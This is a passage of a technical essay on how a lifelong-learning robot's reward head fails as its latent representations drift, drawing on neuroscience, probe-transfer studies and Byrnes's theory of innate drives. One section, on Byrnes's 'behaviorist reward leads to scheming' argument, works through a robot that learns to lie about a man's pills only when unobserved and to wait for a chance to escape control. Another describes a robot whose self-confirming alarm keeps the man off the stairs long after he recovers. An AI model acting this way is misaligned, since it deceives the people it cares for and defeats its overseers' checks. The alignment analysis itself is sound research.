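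Accuracy on comparisons also doesn't measure the size of the scores. If drift shrank every score to a tenth, each comparison would have the same result. This would be harmless if the head were the robot's only source of reward, but it would matter if the robot added a bonus for curiosity, which would then outweigh the man's comfort, or if it stopped a task once the reading passed a fixed threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. The makers can detect shrinkage by also tracking the average penalty from the Bradley–Terry formula. When the rater prefers the option with the higher score, a score difference of 1.2 gives a penalty of 0.26, which rises to 0.63 after a tenfold shrinkage.

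### How fast drift runs in brains

Neuroscientists have measured something close to scores 1 to 3 in mice, using the animals' behaviour in place of the raters' choices. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed the same neurons in five mice for about a month. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into movement. Each mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start told it whether to turn left or right at the end. The mice had learned the task beforehand and did it almost perfectly throughout. The task depends on this brain area, since suppressing activity there in other mice lowered performance from about 85% correct to just above chance.

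On any one day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons predicted the type of trial (white walls and a left turn, or black walls and a right turn) better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that Driscoll and colleagues could identify them. The researchers also modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, running, rewards and other features. Over gaps of 10 to 20 days, only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship to these features.

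The population as a whole did much better. A linear decoder retrained each day, the equivalent of a refitted head, predicted the trial type about equally well all month. A decoder trained on one day and never updated got worse as more days passed, but it stayed above chance. One reason is that neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one trial type. Fewer than 5% switched to the opposite preference, which would have pushed the old decoder towards the wrong answer.

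Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalyzed these recordings to test how long a fixed linear decoder would keep working. They decoded the mouse's position, speed and heading. A decoder fitted to a single day's recording missed the mouse's position by 47 cm on average, in a maze 4.5 m long where chance error was about 1.5 m. These decoders did worse on days further from the one they were fitted to.

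Rule and colleagues then fitted a single decoder to all the recordings from each of four mice, covering 101 to 146 neurons per mouse over 7 to 15 days. It performed slightly but significantly worse than separate decoders fitted to each day. So a reading that tolerates two weeks of drift can exist. But finding it took recordings from the whole period, and people building a reward head in year one don't have recordings from year five.

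A fixed decoder also failed more slowly on the real data than under simulated random drift at the same daily rate. The real drift aligned better than chance with the directions in which activity already varied from one run to the next. It aligned less well with the directions that carried the mouse's position, but still more than random drift would have. Rule and colleagues conclude that drift will eventually make any fixed decoder fail.

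A decoder that continued to learn could keep up with the drift by changing its weights about 10% a day. In the one mouse for which the paper gives the comparison, its position error was within 3% of the all-days decoder's. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from several mice, the necessary change fell below 4% a day. Random drift would have required a change of 93% a day. These rates are encouraging for correcting a reward head in small steps, but the decoder learned from the mouse's true position at every moment, and nobody can tell the robot several times a second how comfortable the old man truly is.

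Not all neuroscientists would describe the brain as drifting. Part of the change might come from the animal's behaviour. If a mouse runs a little differently each week, neurons that respond to running will look as if their code has changed. Driscoll and colleagues found that trials with similar behaviour produced more similar neural activity, but the effect was small compared with the change over weeks. Their model included only the variables they had recorded, so a change in posture or alertness could still account for some of the drift.

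Stability also depends on the brain region. Rule and colleagues note that primary sensory and motor cortex can be remarkably stable, citing work by Gallego and colleagues (2020) on the long-term dynamics of neural populations during consistent behaviour. Driscoll and colleagues call the evidence on motor cortex controversial, since many studies found stability but some found subtle shifts. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that single neurons in the bulb, the first stage of smell in the brain, respond to odours in much the same way for months. The review *Wider Than the Sky* describes the piriform cortex, the next stage, as far less stable.

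Even within one brain region, some information can be read reliably for longer. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* trained classifiers on the first day of five-day experiments and tested them on later days. Accuracy held up best for the animal's surroundings and the outcome of a trial, and less well for its choice of movement. One accuracy figure for a whole reward head could therefore hide a bad reading of one concept behind good readings of the others, so the makers would do better to break the scores down by type of situation.

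These results apply only partly to a lifelong learner. The mice were repeating a task they already knew, so the main experiment measured the drift that occurs when an animal has little new to learn. Two weeks is also short compared with five years.

In one part of the 2017 study, two of the mice each learned two new wall patterns and the turns that went with them. Neural activity changed faster within a session, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same. Learning new concepts therefore did not seem to speed up the drift of old ones, though this evidence comes from only two mice. The neurons that responded to the new patterns came disproportionately from those that had responded to the familiar ones in the previous ten days. If an artificial world model behaved similarly, a new concept such as telephone fraud would tend to be represented by latents that the old head already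 reads.

### How well readings of language models survive

*Linear Probes Transfer* comes closest to measuring the four scores on artificial networks. It used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is the same kind of figure as accuracy on comparisons. The table shows the results, in percentages, of moving a probe trained on each base model to a successor that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning.

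| Base model | Original probe, base model | Original probe, successor | Retrained probe, successor | Original probe, successor, new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8 | 89.7 | 93.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 82.5 |

The probes did almost as well after further training, but 12 to 19 points worse on new kinds of prompt. This matches the pattern where results look fine on stored comparisons but not on fresh ones. Some of the drop is due to harder prompts, since a classifier that saw only the text also fell, from 73% to 64%. The last column also differs from score 4 because it uses the original probe instead of the retrained one.

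Labelled comparisons were the only reliable way to tell whether the probes still worked. Measuring how far the latents had turned would avoid the need for labels, but it underestimated how much separation the probes kept. In these models, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees. Judging by the turn alone, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the successor. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was in directions to which the probe gives no weight. When the paper included the developers' chat models, whose turns were between 17 and 34 degrees, the size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy.

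The successors had trained on 800,000 samples prepared with the stronger model, far more than most fine-tuning uses. The paper left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely changed. Their cosine similarity to the base model's activations was at least 0.9998 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. A probe that still works after such a small change is no evidence about what would happen over years of learning. Even the distilled models had only one long round of further training after their original training was complete, whereas the robot would keep forming new concepts.

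Readings can also fail for some concepts and keep working for others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between two small language models of different sizes. Most of the probes worked reasonably well, but those for programming code and for human languages did not until the researchers retrained them. Because these were two separate models rather than one model at two points in time, the result is more useful for learning how to diagnose a failure than for predicting how often failures will happen.

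Where in the network the head reads may matter as much as how long the network trains. Laubrock tested six families of language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. He asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and trained probes to make the same judgement from the models' hidden states. Some probes read the hidden states at the words of the text, and others at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

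He measured the loss in d′, the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of text divided by the spread of the readings. Probes at the words of the text lost at most 0.15 on average when he moved them between the two versions of a model. Probes at the last position lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A probe that started at 92% accuracy on comparisons would fall to about 90% with a loss of 0.15, about 82% with a loss of 0.7, and about 53% with a loss of 1.9.

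The good result at the words of the text is weaker than it looks, because on two of the three collections of texts most of those probes already had the maximum score, where a moderate loss might not show. On the third collection, short chat messages, scores had room to fall, and the largest loss was still only 0.16. At the last position, retraining the probes did not always help. In four of the six families, probes trained afresh on the assistant version did worse on at least one collection than probes trained on the raw model, so some of the information had become harder to read or been lost.

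If the household robot resembles these models, a reward head that reads the robot's representation of the scene should keep working longer than one that reads latents close to its decisions. This is a guess, because it extrapolates from text judgements to a robot's world model, but it gives the makers a reason to run the test at several places in the network before choosing where to attach the head.

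The most relevant result for a lifelong learner comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then continued training on text that used only half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions but could still interpret them in context. Their internal representation of the missing expansions began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

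The change in behaviour seems to come from a steady push by the new data, so the distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of updates. The later decay of the unused representation looks like accumulated noise. Each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction and nothing in the data restores the representation, so the distance grows with the square root of the number of updates. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the steady push should therefore need 10 times as many updates to move the weights equally far, and the noise should need 100 times as many. Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates, and both predictions held. When they altered the training to stop the push on the missing expansions, the representation still decayed on the same schedule.

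The same order of events appeared in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth update. Its representation of French sentences deteriorated only after about the hundredth, and from then on it was also much slower to relearn the language. In two models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the two losses appeared only in some cases. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small networks and from training on narrower data, whereas a robot would also encounter new things.

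Some of the robot's experience would still narrow. Suppose the man moves his bedroom downstairs in year two and stops using the stairs. From then on, no new recording trains the latents that distinguish a steady climb from a dangerous one. Noise can wear that distinction away while the robot still looks after him well on the ground floor, so nobody would notice from its behaviour until he tried the stairs again. Retesting on the stored comparisons from year one, which include the stairs, would reveal the loss earlier, as a fall in scores 2 and 3. A single test soon after an update could easily come too early to find it, so the makers would have to repeat the test for as long as the robot keeps learning.

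## How innate drives stay tied to fixed sensory channels

The makers of the household robot have to keep collecting raters' choices to find out whether its reward head still works. Brains have a similar problem because their representations also drift, yet people who have learned an enormous amount since childhood still like sugar and dislike pain. Byrnes's account of innate drives suggests that this is because the senses keep supplying new labels, which correct the part of the brain's reward function that reads changing representations.

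### The detector and the predictor

Byrnes describes the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) as a solution to the symbol grounding problem. The concepts in a learned world model are unlabelled patterns, and the genome can't specify in advance which pattern will represent a spider, yet that pattern must still set off an innate reaction. His solution is also relevant to drift, because a process that can find an unlabelled concept once can find it again after it has moved.

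1. A hardwired detector in the brainstem takes its input directly from the eyes. It responds to small skittering shapes and sets off a jolt of arousal.
2. A learned predictor, probably in the amygdala or a nearby region, takes the cortex's current latents as its input. It learns to predict the reaction, with the detector's signal as the label.
3. The prediction can set off the reaction by itself, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. People therefore get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, although the detector has had no input.
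4. The next real spider corrects the predictor. If the detector fires and the prediction was too low, the predictor's weights change so that similar latents produce a higher prediction next time.

In the simplest version the prediction is w·z, the same kind of weighted sum as in the robot's reward head. After each labelled event the weights change by

Δw = α(s − w·z)z,

where s is the label (1 if the detector fires, 0 if it doesn't) and α is the learning rate. Suppose the latents for a spider are (1, 0) and the predictor has learned the weights (1, 0), so it predicts 1. If later learning turns the latents by 90 degrees, the same spider produces (0, 1) and a prediction of 0. The detector still fires, because its input comes from the eyes. With a learning rate of 0.1, each sighting closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after 22 sightings the prediction is back to 0.9. Without new labels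 it would have stayed at 0.

If the latents keep drifting, the predictor stays slightly behind. If drift lowers the prediction by 0.01 between one label and the next, the error settles at about 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. If labels came a tenth as often, the drift between them would be ten times as large, the error would settle at about 1, and the predictor would no longer respond to spiders at all. Frequent labels also kept Rule and colleagues' self-updating decoder accurate.

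The spider detector is stable because it is crude, and nothing the person later learns about spiders improves it. Byrnes compares it to a circuit that detects blobs and motion textures, far less capable than a modern image classifier. A centipede or a harmless spider will trigger it, but it may miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still.

The label also has to arrive while the latents represent the right thing. If someone is daydreaming about dinner when a spider appears, a naive update would attach the alarm to dinner. Byrnes proposes that the detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes towards the spider and forces attention onto it. He suggests that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see. Evolution seems to have set the timing differently for food. Nausea puts people off whatever they tasted a few hours earlier, which is roughly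 how long a toxic food takes to make them ill. This rule can still produce a wrong label. For example, a child who gets carsick a few hours after eating mushrooms may hate them for years.

### When the predictor stops learning

Social drives also need a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He thinks the brainstem has detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and certain kinds of touch, which all switch the flag on. A learned predictor can also switch it on for people who aren't present.

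Here constant correction would do harm. When someone thinks about an absent friend, the detectors are silent. If the predictor treated this silence as a label of 0, then at a learning rate of 0.1 its output would fall from 1 to 0.1 after 22 such thoughts. Thinking about the friend would stop counting as thinking about a person. Byrnes's answer, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, is a gate on the learning rate:

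Δw = g·α(s − w·z)z,

where g is 1 while the senses pick up a person and 0 otherwise. The predictor keeps running when g is 0, but its weights don't change. Most people therefore don't learn, from all the hours when their friends are away, that cheating an absent friend is fine.

While the gate is closed, drift also goes uncorrected. During a year of complete isolation, a person's predictor would keep fixed weights while the latents changed, like the robot's year-one reward head. In ordinary life, the gate opens every day, which allows correction.

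In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues both sides of whether human decency needs this regular contact and leaves the question open. His imagined pessimist points out that people start to think and behave badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. His optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that programmers might be able to adjust whatever makes the contact necessary, though the pessimist doubts this.

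A predictor can also block its own correction. In someone with a spider phobia, the mere idea of a spider produces a strong prediction of a fear reaction, and that prediction triggers the reaction. In the formula, s now equals w·z, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. A garden spider does no harm, but no signal in the brain marks the fear as undeserved. Byrnes, who takes the idea from Scott Alexander's 2021 essay on "trapped priors", argues that thousands of encounters might leave the fear intact, and that changing it might take carefully designed exposure therapy. Avoiding cellars and sheds gives the fear even fewer chances to change. Byrnes bases this argument on the proposed mechanism and offers no clinical data for it.

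A robot built this way could have the same problem. Suppose its predictor learned during a bad first week that the stairs mean danger, and that this prediction alone can trigger the alarm. The robot would keep the man off the stairs long after he had recovered, and would treat each alarm as evidence that the prediction was right.

### From one's own feelings to other people's

No sense organ detects whether another person is happy. Byrnes proposes that the brain gets its labels for other people's feelings from its own body.

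His example is a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor reads visual latents and learns that Zoe's approach usually means stress for the employee. A second predictor reads the latents that represent feelings and learns only while the employee is paying attention to their own body, so it learns the seemingly trivial association between the latent for feeling stressed and being stressed. When the employee looks at Zoe, the conspecific flag cuts the feeling latents off from the employee's own body for a fraction of a second, and those latents then settle on whatever feeling fits Zoe. If Zoe seems stressed, the second predictor's output passes that on to the Steering Subsystem.

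The Steering Subsystem can turn this reading into reward. If the other person counts as a friend, their apparent pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. An enemy's apparent pleasure is unpleasant and their displeasure is rewarding, which produces spite. Arousal scales the reaction up or down, so a boss's mood produces a stronger one than a neighbour's. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. The circuit is most active in a person when someone has just turned to look at them or said hello, and that someone is usually thinking about them at the time. In later posts he calls the two drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

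If this is right, a fixed channel can support a reward for something it doesn't detect. A person's own body provides labels for pleasure and pain during every waking hour, which keep the reading of feelings up to date. But these labels can correct the reading of other people's feelings only while the world model represents "my pain" and "her pain" in largely the same latents. If learning split that concept in two, as it split looking comfortable from being comfortable in the robot, the person's own pain would correct only the reading of "my pain".

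### How much of the account is established

Byrnes is certain about the detectors and the predictors, feels good about the role of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and calls his specific social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. He wrote in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that his examples were meant to show what kind of algorithm to look for and were not complete or accurate descriptions. The 2026 preprint is still subtitled "a sketch". He is also guessing at the location of the conspecific flag, and suggests finding the face detector first and then testing each place it connects to.

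Separate lines of research support some of the parts.

Newborn babies turn their eyes further to follow a simple face-like pattern than to follow one with the same features scrambled. They have had almost no time to learn what a face looks like, so the preference is probably built in. It may be a preference for any pattern with more detail in its upper half, which would make the detector very crude but would still fit Byrnes's account.

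Chicks show how a crude innate preference can guide learning. In imprinting, a newly hatched chick learns to follow a conspicuous moving object, normally its mother. Even before imprinting, chicks tend to approach objects with the head and neck of a hen. This preference directs the chick to roughly the right object, and the chick then learns the details of that object.

The closest evidence for defer-to-predictor mode comes from research on hunger. In 2015, Chen and colleagues recorded from neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are active when the animal is hungry. The neurons' activity changed within seconds of a hungry mouse detecting food, before it ate any. The stomach could not yet have signalled a meal, so the neurons must have been responding to some kind of forecast. The experiment does not show that forecast errors retrain the predictor in the way Byrnes describes.

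In 2013, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a certain lever appeared just before a very strong salt solution entered their mouths. The rats came to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in this new state. A value function trained only by temporal-difference learning would still have scored the lever as bad, because nothing had happened to update it. In Byrnes's scheme, a learned predictor forecasts salt when the lever appears, and a hardwired circuit sets the value of salt at that moment. An agent that could apply its true reward function to imagined situations would behave the same way, so the result does not prove his scheme.

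There is less evidence on the social circuit. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites two studies of rats. In one, by Márquez and colleagues, rats helped other rats by choosing an arm of a T-shaped maze. In the other, by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms. Byrnes concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, because rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats may simply find that squeak rewarding.

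None of these experiments measured whether sensory labels keep a learned reading accurate as the underlying representations drift. The claim that they do is an inference from how the parts would work together.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AGI, prefers an explanation he calls "correlation guided proxy matching", which he describes as a generalisation of imprinting. He argues that the concept an innate drive needs is a small target that could be anywhere in a large learned world model. His best guess is that the brain uses a crude innate signal as a stand-in for the concept, and the drive attaches to the learned representation that correlates best with that signal.

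Byrnes's predictor also relies on correlation with a crude detector, so the two explanations overlap. Whether drift causes problems depends on whether the matching ever ends. A gosling can probably manage with one early match, because its mother's appearance hardly changes. But if its own representations later drifted, an attachment fixed in the first days would fail like the robot's year-one head. However, a comment under *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* casually speculates that an imprinting predictor that kept updating might gradually start responding to patterns in noise. Alternatively, the predictor might switch off in adolescence and leave the goose to other drives, such as wanting to be with geese it knows well.

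### Sensory labels and human comparisons

The table compares an innate drive of the kind Byrnes describes with the household robot's reward head.

| | Innate drive | Reward head trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Hardwired detectors in the senses and the body | Raters' choices between recordings |
| Frequency | Up to one a second or more | Perhaps 1,000 a day |
| Cost of a label | Almost nothing once the detector exists | Perhaps half a minute of a person's time |
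| What it can express | Whatever simple detectors respond to, and what learned predictors build on that | Anything raters can judge from a recording |
| Exposure to drift | Low while labels keep coming, high when the gate is closed or the reaction confirms itself | High unless the makers keep collecting labels and retraining |
| Exposure to gaming | Fakes that trigger the detector | Behaviour that only looks good to raters, and errors in the head |

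As an illustration, suppose a detector provides one label a second for 16 waking hours, or 57,600 labels a day. If the robot's makers collected 1,000 comparisons a day at 30 seconds each, they would need a little over eight hours of a rater's time. Matching the detector would take 480 hours of rating a day, or 60 raters working eight-hour days.

The count overstates the advantage, because labels a second apart are mostly repeats. If the scene in front of a person changed only every five minutes, and each scene counted as one independent label, the day would yield 192 labels, fewer than the raters provide. Sensory labels still have an advantage in timing, because they arrive while the agent is using its current latents, in whatever situation it is in. To get a label from a rater, the makers have to record the situation, show it to the rater and wait for the answer.

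### What fixed channels cannot detect

A tongue can detect sugar and a simple circuit can detect something like a face, but no sense detects honesty. Fixed channels also respond to substitutes. Artificial sweetener tastes sweet without providing the energy of sugar, and puppies bring out some of the feelings people have for their children. If the robot's makers gave it a fixed detector for smiles, a photograph of the man smiling might trigger the detector without any drift in how it works.

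In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how such errors would affect an AGI with humanlike sympathy. If its detectors missed people, the AGI might be as indifferent to human welfare as people are to the welfare of bacteria. If they responded too readily, it might spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears. Accurate detectors would not completely solve the problem. People constantly make half-conscious choices about whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and they tend to choose whichever feels better. So even when the detector works, the learned part of a person's brain can avoid the discomfort of someone's suffering by not thinking of them as a person.

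Many people still care about honesty, and Byrnes sees two ways Approval Reward could produce this. In what he calls the person-first pathway, someone admires people who value honesty and comes to take pride in honesty too. He distrusts this route for AGI because an AGI would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. In the desire-first pathway, someone who hates confusion and loves working things out comes to admire others like that, and then takes pride in being clear and truthful. Byrnes prefers this route, though he says nobody who understood AI but knew nothing about humans would propose anything so convoluted. He doesn't know whether it would survive the changes a powerful AGI would go through.

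With preference reward, raters can target honesty directly by marking down every lie they notice. This makes preference reward far more expressive than a taste for sugar, but it doesn't penalise the lies that raters miss.

### Rewarding only visible behaviour

Byrnes's objection to "behaviorist" reward functions rests on this point, and he argues it in full in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). Over many episodes, such a reward function reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. He expects the agent to end up with the second rule, which fits the rewards better, and eventually to scheme, that is, to pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

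Suppose the robot forgets to give the man his pills, and telling him he has already had them saves it trouble worth 1 point. The makers catch one lie in ten, and a caught lie scores −5. Lying then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4 points on average. If they raise the penalty to 20 points, the average falls to −1.1, which would deter a robot that couldn't tell when anyone was checking. But a robot with a good world model can often tell, so it learns a value of −20 for lying when someone checks and +1 for lying when nobody does. The higher penalty therefore teaches it to lie only when nobody is checking, rather than to be honest.

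The makers could stage opportunities to lie and punish the robot when it takes them. Byrnes thinks such traps are a useful check but won't change what the robot wants. He compares it to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot later leaves the gates open and a bus waiting, the prisoner will go, because he still wants to leave and the punishments have only taught him which escapes fail.

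A commenter on that essay raises the most substantial objection. He argues that the systems overseeing an AI only have to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them, which is still hard but much easier than making them perfect. He also points out that reward covers only a limited period. Secretly gathering power should appeal to an agent only if it increases the agent's reward within that period, and so far the periods have been short. He concludes that Byrnes has shown that scheming might happen, but not that it is inevitable.

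Byrnes replied that people make plans lasting decades, whatever period their past rewards covered, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. He also said he was arguing only about what an AGI would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, and that an AGI might never have such a chance. But he accepted some of the criticism and toned down parts of the essay.

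The objection is convincing for systems that do short tasks under an overseer about as capable as they are. It is weaker for the household robot, which plans over months. Drift weakens it further, because a reward head that no longer matches the latents makes the same mistakes every time, and an agent can learn to exploit them.

Another commenter wants the reward function to be pessimistic about uncertain estimates, for example by subtracting five standard deviations from each one. A strange plan with an estimated reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 would then score −2, below the 0.5 scored by a familiar plan with an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent would also have a reason to investigate the strange plan safely before trying it. This would help against the inflated readings that planning tends to select, provided the standard deviations are accurate. After the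 latents rotate, an old reward head might produce a wrong estimate with a small standard deviation.

A reward head that reads latents can in principle escape Byrnes's argument, because it can penalise a lie nobody notices. The robot's reward head only partly has this advantage. Its input includes the robot's own thoughts, but its labels come from raters who watched recordings, so it may have learned to respond to the latents for a lie that people can notice. A third commenter added that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well as the outward ones, and Byrnes partly agreed.

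This leaves the question of why most people don't learn to harm others whenever they can get away with it. In 2025 Byrnes argued that the gate is part of the reason, because the brain stops updating compassion while other people are absent. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* revises this view. Byrnes still thinks the brain pauses these updates, but he now thinks that pausing alone produces phobias and risk aversion, not kindness. A ruthless AGI that was merely afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan. In his example of distant aliens whom nobody will ever see, the aliens are protected because the person's reward depends on whether the person believes the aliens are happy.

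The reading has to be attached to the right belief and stay attached as the world model changes. According to Byrnes, continued updating eventually leads to specification gaming, while stopping leaves the old reactions attached to shifting concepts. Both options seem unacceptable to him, but if he has to choose, he leans towards continuing to update, as people already do.

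## Holding the representations or the reading in place

Updating the reward head requires new labels for as long as the robot runs, but the household robot's makers stopped collecting them after year one. They could instead try to keep the old head working without new labels, either by training the encoder so that its latents stay where they were or by letting the latents move and translating them back. A more radical plan bypasses the reward head and fixes a desire directly in the value function.

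### Penalising movement

The makers already have an anchor set, the raw recordings they stored in year one, and a saved copy of the year-one encoder. While the world model keeps learning, they can add a penalty to its loss:

L = L_world + λ · (1/n) Σ ‖E_new(oᵢ) − E_old(oᵢ)‖².

Here oᵢ is one of the n anchor recordings, E_old is the saved encoder, E_new is the encoder in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The 30-degree rotation moved situation A from (1, 1) to (0.37, 1.37), a squared distance of 0.54. Since the rotation did not improve the robot's predictions, even a small λ makes the total loss lower when the encoder keeps its old coordinates. A weak penalty can therefore prevent most coordinate drift with almost no harm to the predictions.

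The penalty makes predictions worse when improving them requires the latents to move. Suppose the robot would predict best if the comfort latent for a recording moved by 1 unit, and the prediction loss is the square of the remaining distance. If the latent moves by x, the total loss is (1 − x)² + λx², which is lowest at x = 1/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Prediction improvement lost | Change in the old head's score |
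|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 83% | 0.2 |

A penalty strong enough to preserve the robot's reward also blocks its learning. For example, the robot might discover in year four that a tremor visible in some year-one recordings was an early sign of Parkinson's disease. A strong penalty would hold the latents for those recordings close to where they were before the discovery.

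Even a strong penalty does not determine whether the old comfort latent will come to represent looking comfortable or being comfortable. The two coincide in every year-one recording, so the latent could later represent either one without being penalized.

Engineers who build image search have tested this penalty. A search system stores an embedding (a list of numbers that represents an image) for each of its photographs, sometimes billions of them. When the engineers train a better network, they have to recompute all the embeddings unless they can compare the new network's embeddings directly with the old ones. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, tried several ways to make this possible for face recognition. They trained the old network on half the people in a collection of 59,000 celebrities and the new network on all of them. The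 table shows how often each combination matched two images of the same person, at a setting that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. It also shows how often each combination found the right person in a search.

| New network's training | Images compared | Same person recognised | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Old network only) | Old with old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| No constraint | New with old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
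| Squared-distance penalty | New with old | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Old classifier kept fixed | New with old | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Old classifier kept fixed | New with new | 85.4% | 73.9% |
| No constraint | New with new | 87.0% | 76.9% |

The squared-distance penalty failed almost completely. Shen and colleagues suspect that it constrains the network too locally and too tightly. This failure is weaker evidence against using the penalty in the robot than it seems, because their methods are meant to work even for a new network with a different design and no shared starting point. The robot's encoder starts each update from its existing latents, so the penalty only has to keep them in place.

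What worked was to keep the old classifier, the last layer of the old network, and train the new network so that this classifier could still sort the old images correctly. For the robot, the equivalent is to freeze the year-one head and add its errors on the old comparisons to the world model's loss:

L = L_world + λ · L_BT(w_old, E_new),

where L_BT is the average Bradley–Terry penalty when the old head w_old scores the new latents. If the robot has 1,000 latents, the squared-distance penalty restricts all of them, whereas this one restricts only the combination that the head reads. The smile latent could move freely as long as it stayed out of the reward. In the face experiments, the constraint cost the new network 1.6 percentage points in recognising pairs and 3 points in search.

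Compatibility did not hold for every network. When Shen and colleagues added a final step that removed negative numbers from the new embeddings, recognition against the old ones fell to 34.7%. Changing the training loss also broke compatibility in one case. The robot's makers therefore could not assume that an old head would still work after they redesigned the encoder.

### Many updates

A robot that learns for years will be updated many times. Shen and colleagues trained a chain of three networks on a quarter, a half and all of their data, making each new network compatible only with the one before. Recognition between the third network and the first was 54.0%, slightly below the 56.3% between the second and the first but well above the 41.5% for the first network alone.

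Results are much worse over longer chains of updates. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, taught networks new classes of image in up to 30 successive updates, using a small store of old images. For every pair of versions, they checked whether searching the earlier version's stored embeddings with the later version gave better results than using the earlier version alone. When they used an adapted form of Shen and colleagues' method on photographs of birds, all pairs passed after one update, 26% after 15, and 8% after 30.

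This test is strict because a later version fails if it only matches the earlier one. The robot's makers need only avoid a decline, so they might do better than 8%. But the same downward trend appeared on all three image collections for nearly every method.

The methods that lasted longest fix the directions of the classes before training starts. A regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, has d + 1 corners in d dimensions, all equally far from each other. Each class gets a corner, and the remaining corners are reserved for classes added later. Training pulls the embeddings of each class's images towards its corner, so the classes should stay in place while the network improves. *CoReS* (2021) had already used fixed class positions to avoid learning maps between old and new embeddings. Biondi and colleagues added a second loss that ties each image's new embedding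 to its previous one. With their method, 60% of the pairs of bird networks still passed after 30 updates, and 77% did in another collection where no competing method exceeded 2%.

They also proved that fixed corners give compatibility on average, assuming that each class's cluster tightens around its corner with every update. After one update on the birds, average accuracy was 41.6% with fixed corners and 46.8% with ordinary training with stored images. After 30 updates, it was 42.0% with fixed corners and 38.5% with ordinary training.

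A robot's makers could reserve directions for comfort, pain and other concepts in the same way. They would have to name those concepts in advance and label examples of each, which is hard to do for "looking after him well". When the concept of comfort split in two, they would also have to decide which half kept the reserved direction. If they left that choice to training, the world model might put "looks comfortable" there.

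### Translating new latents into old ones

The makers can also leave the encoder alone and correct its output. If the latents have only rotated, standard linear algebra recovers the rotation:

1. Run the anchor recordings through the saved encoder and put the resulting latents in the rows of a matrix, Z_old. Run the same recordings through today's encoder to get Z_new.
2. Compute Z_newᵀ Z_old and take its singular value decomposition, U S Vᵀ. This splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch S and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection).
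3. Leave out the stretch and multiply the rest to get Q = U Vᵀ. Among all rotations and reflections, Q brings the new anchors closest to the old ones in total squared distance.
4. Multiply each new latent vector z by Q and give the result to the old head.

For the 30-degree case, take situations A and B as the anchors. The rows of Z_old are (1, 1) and (0.4, 0), and the rows of Z_new are (0.37, 1.37) and (0.35, 0.20). The product in step 2 has the rows (0.50, 0.37) and (1.45, 1.37), and its decomposition gives

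Q = [0.87, −0.50; 0.50, 0.87],

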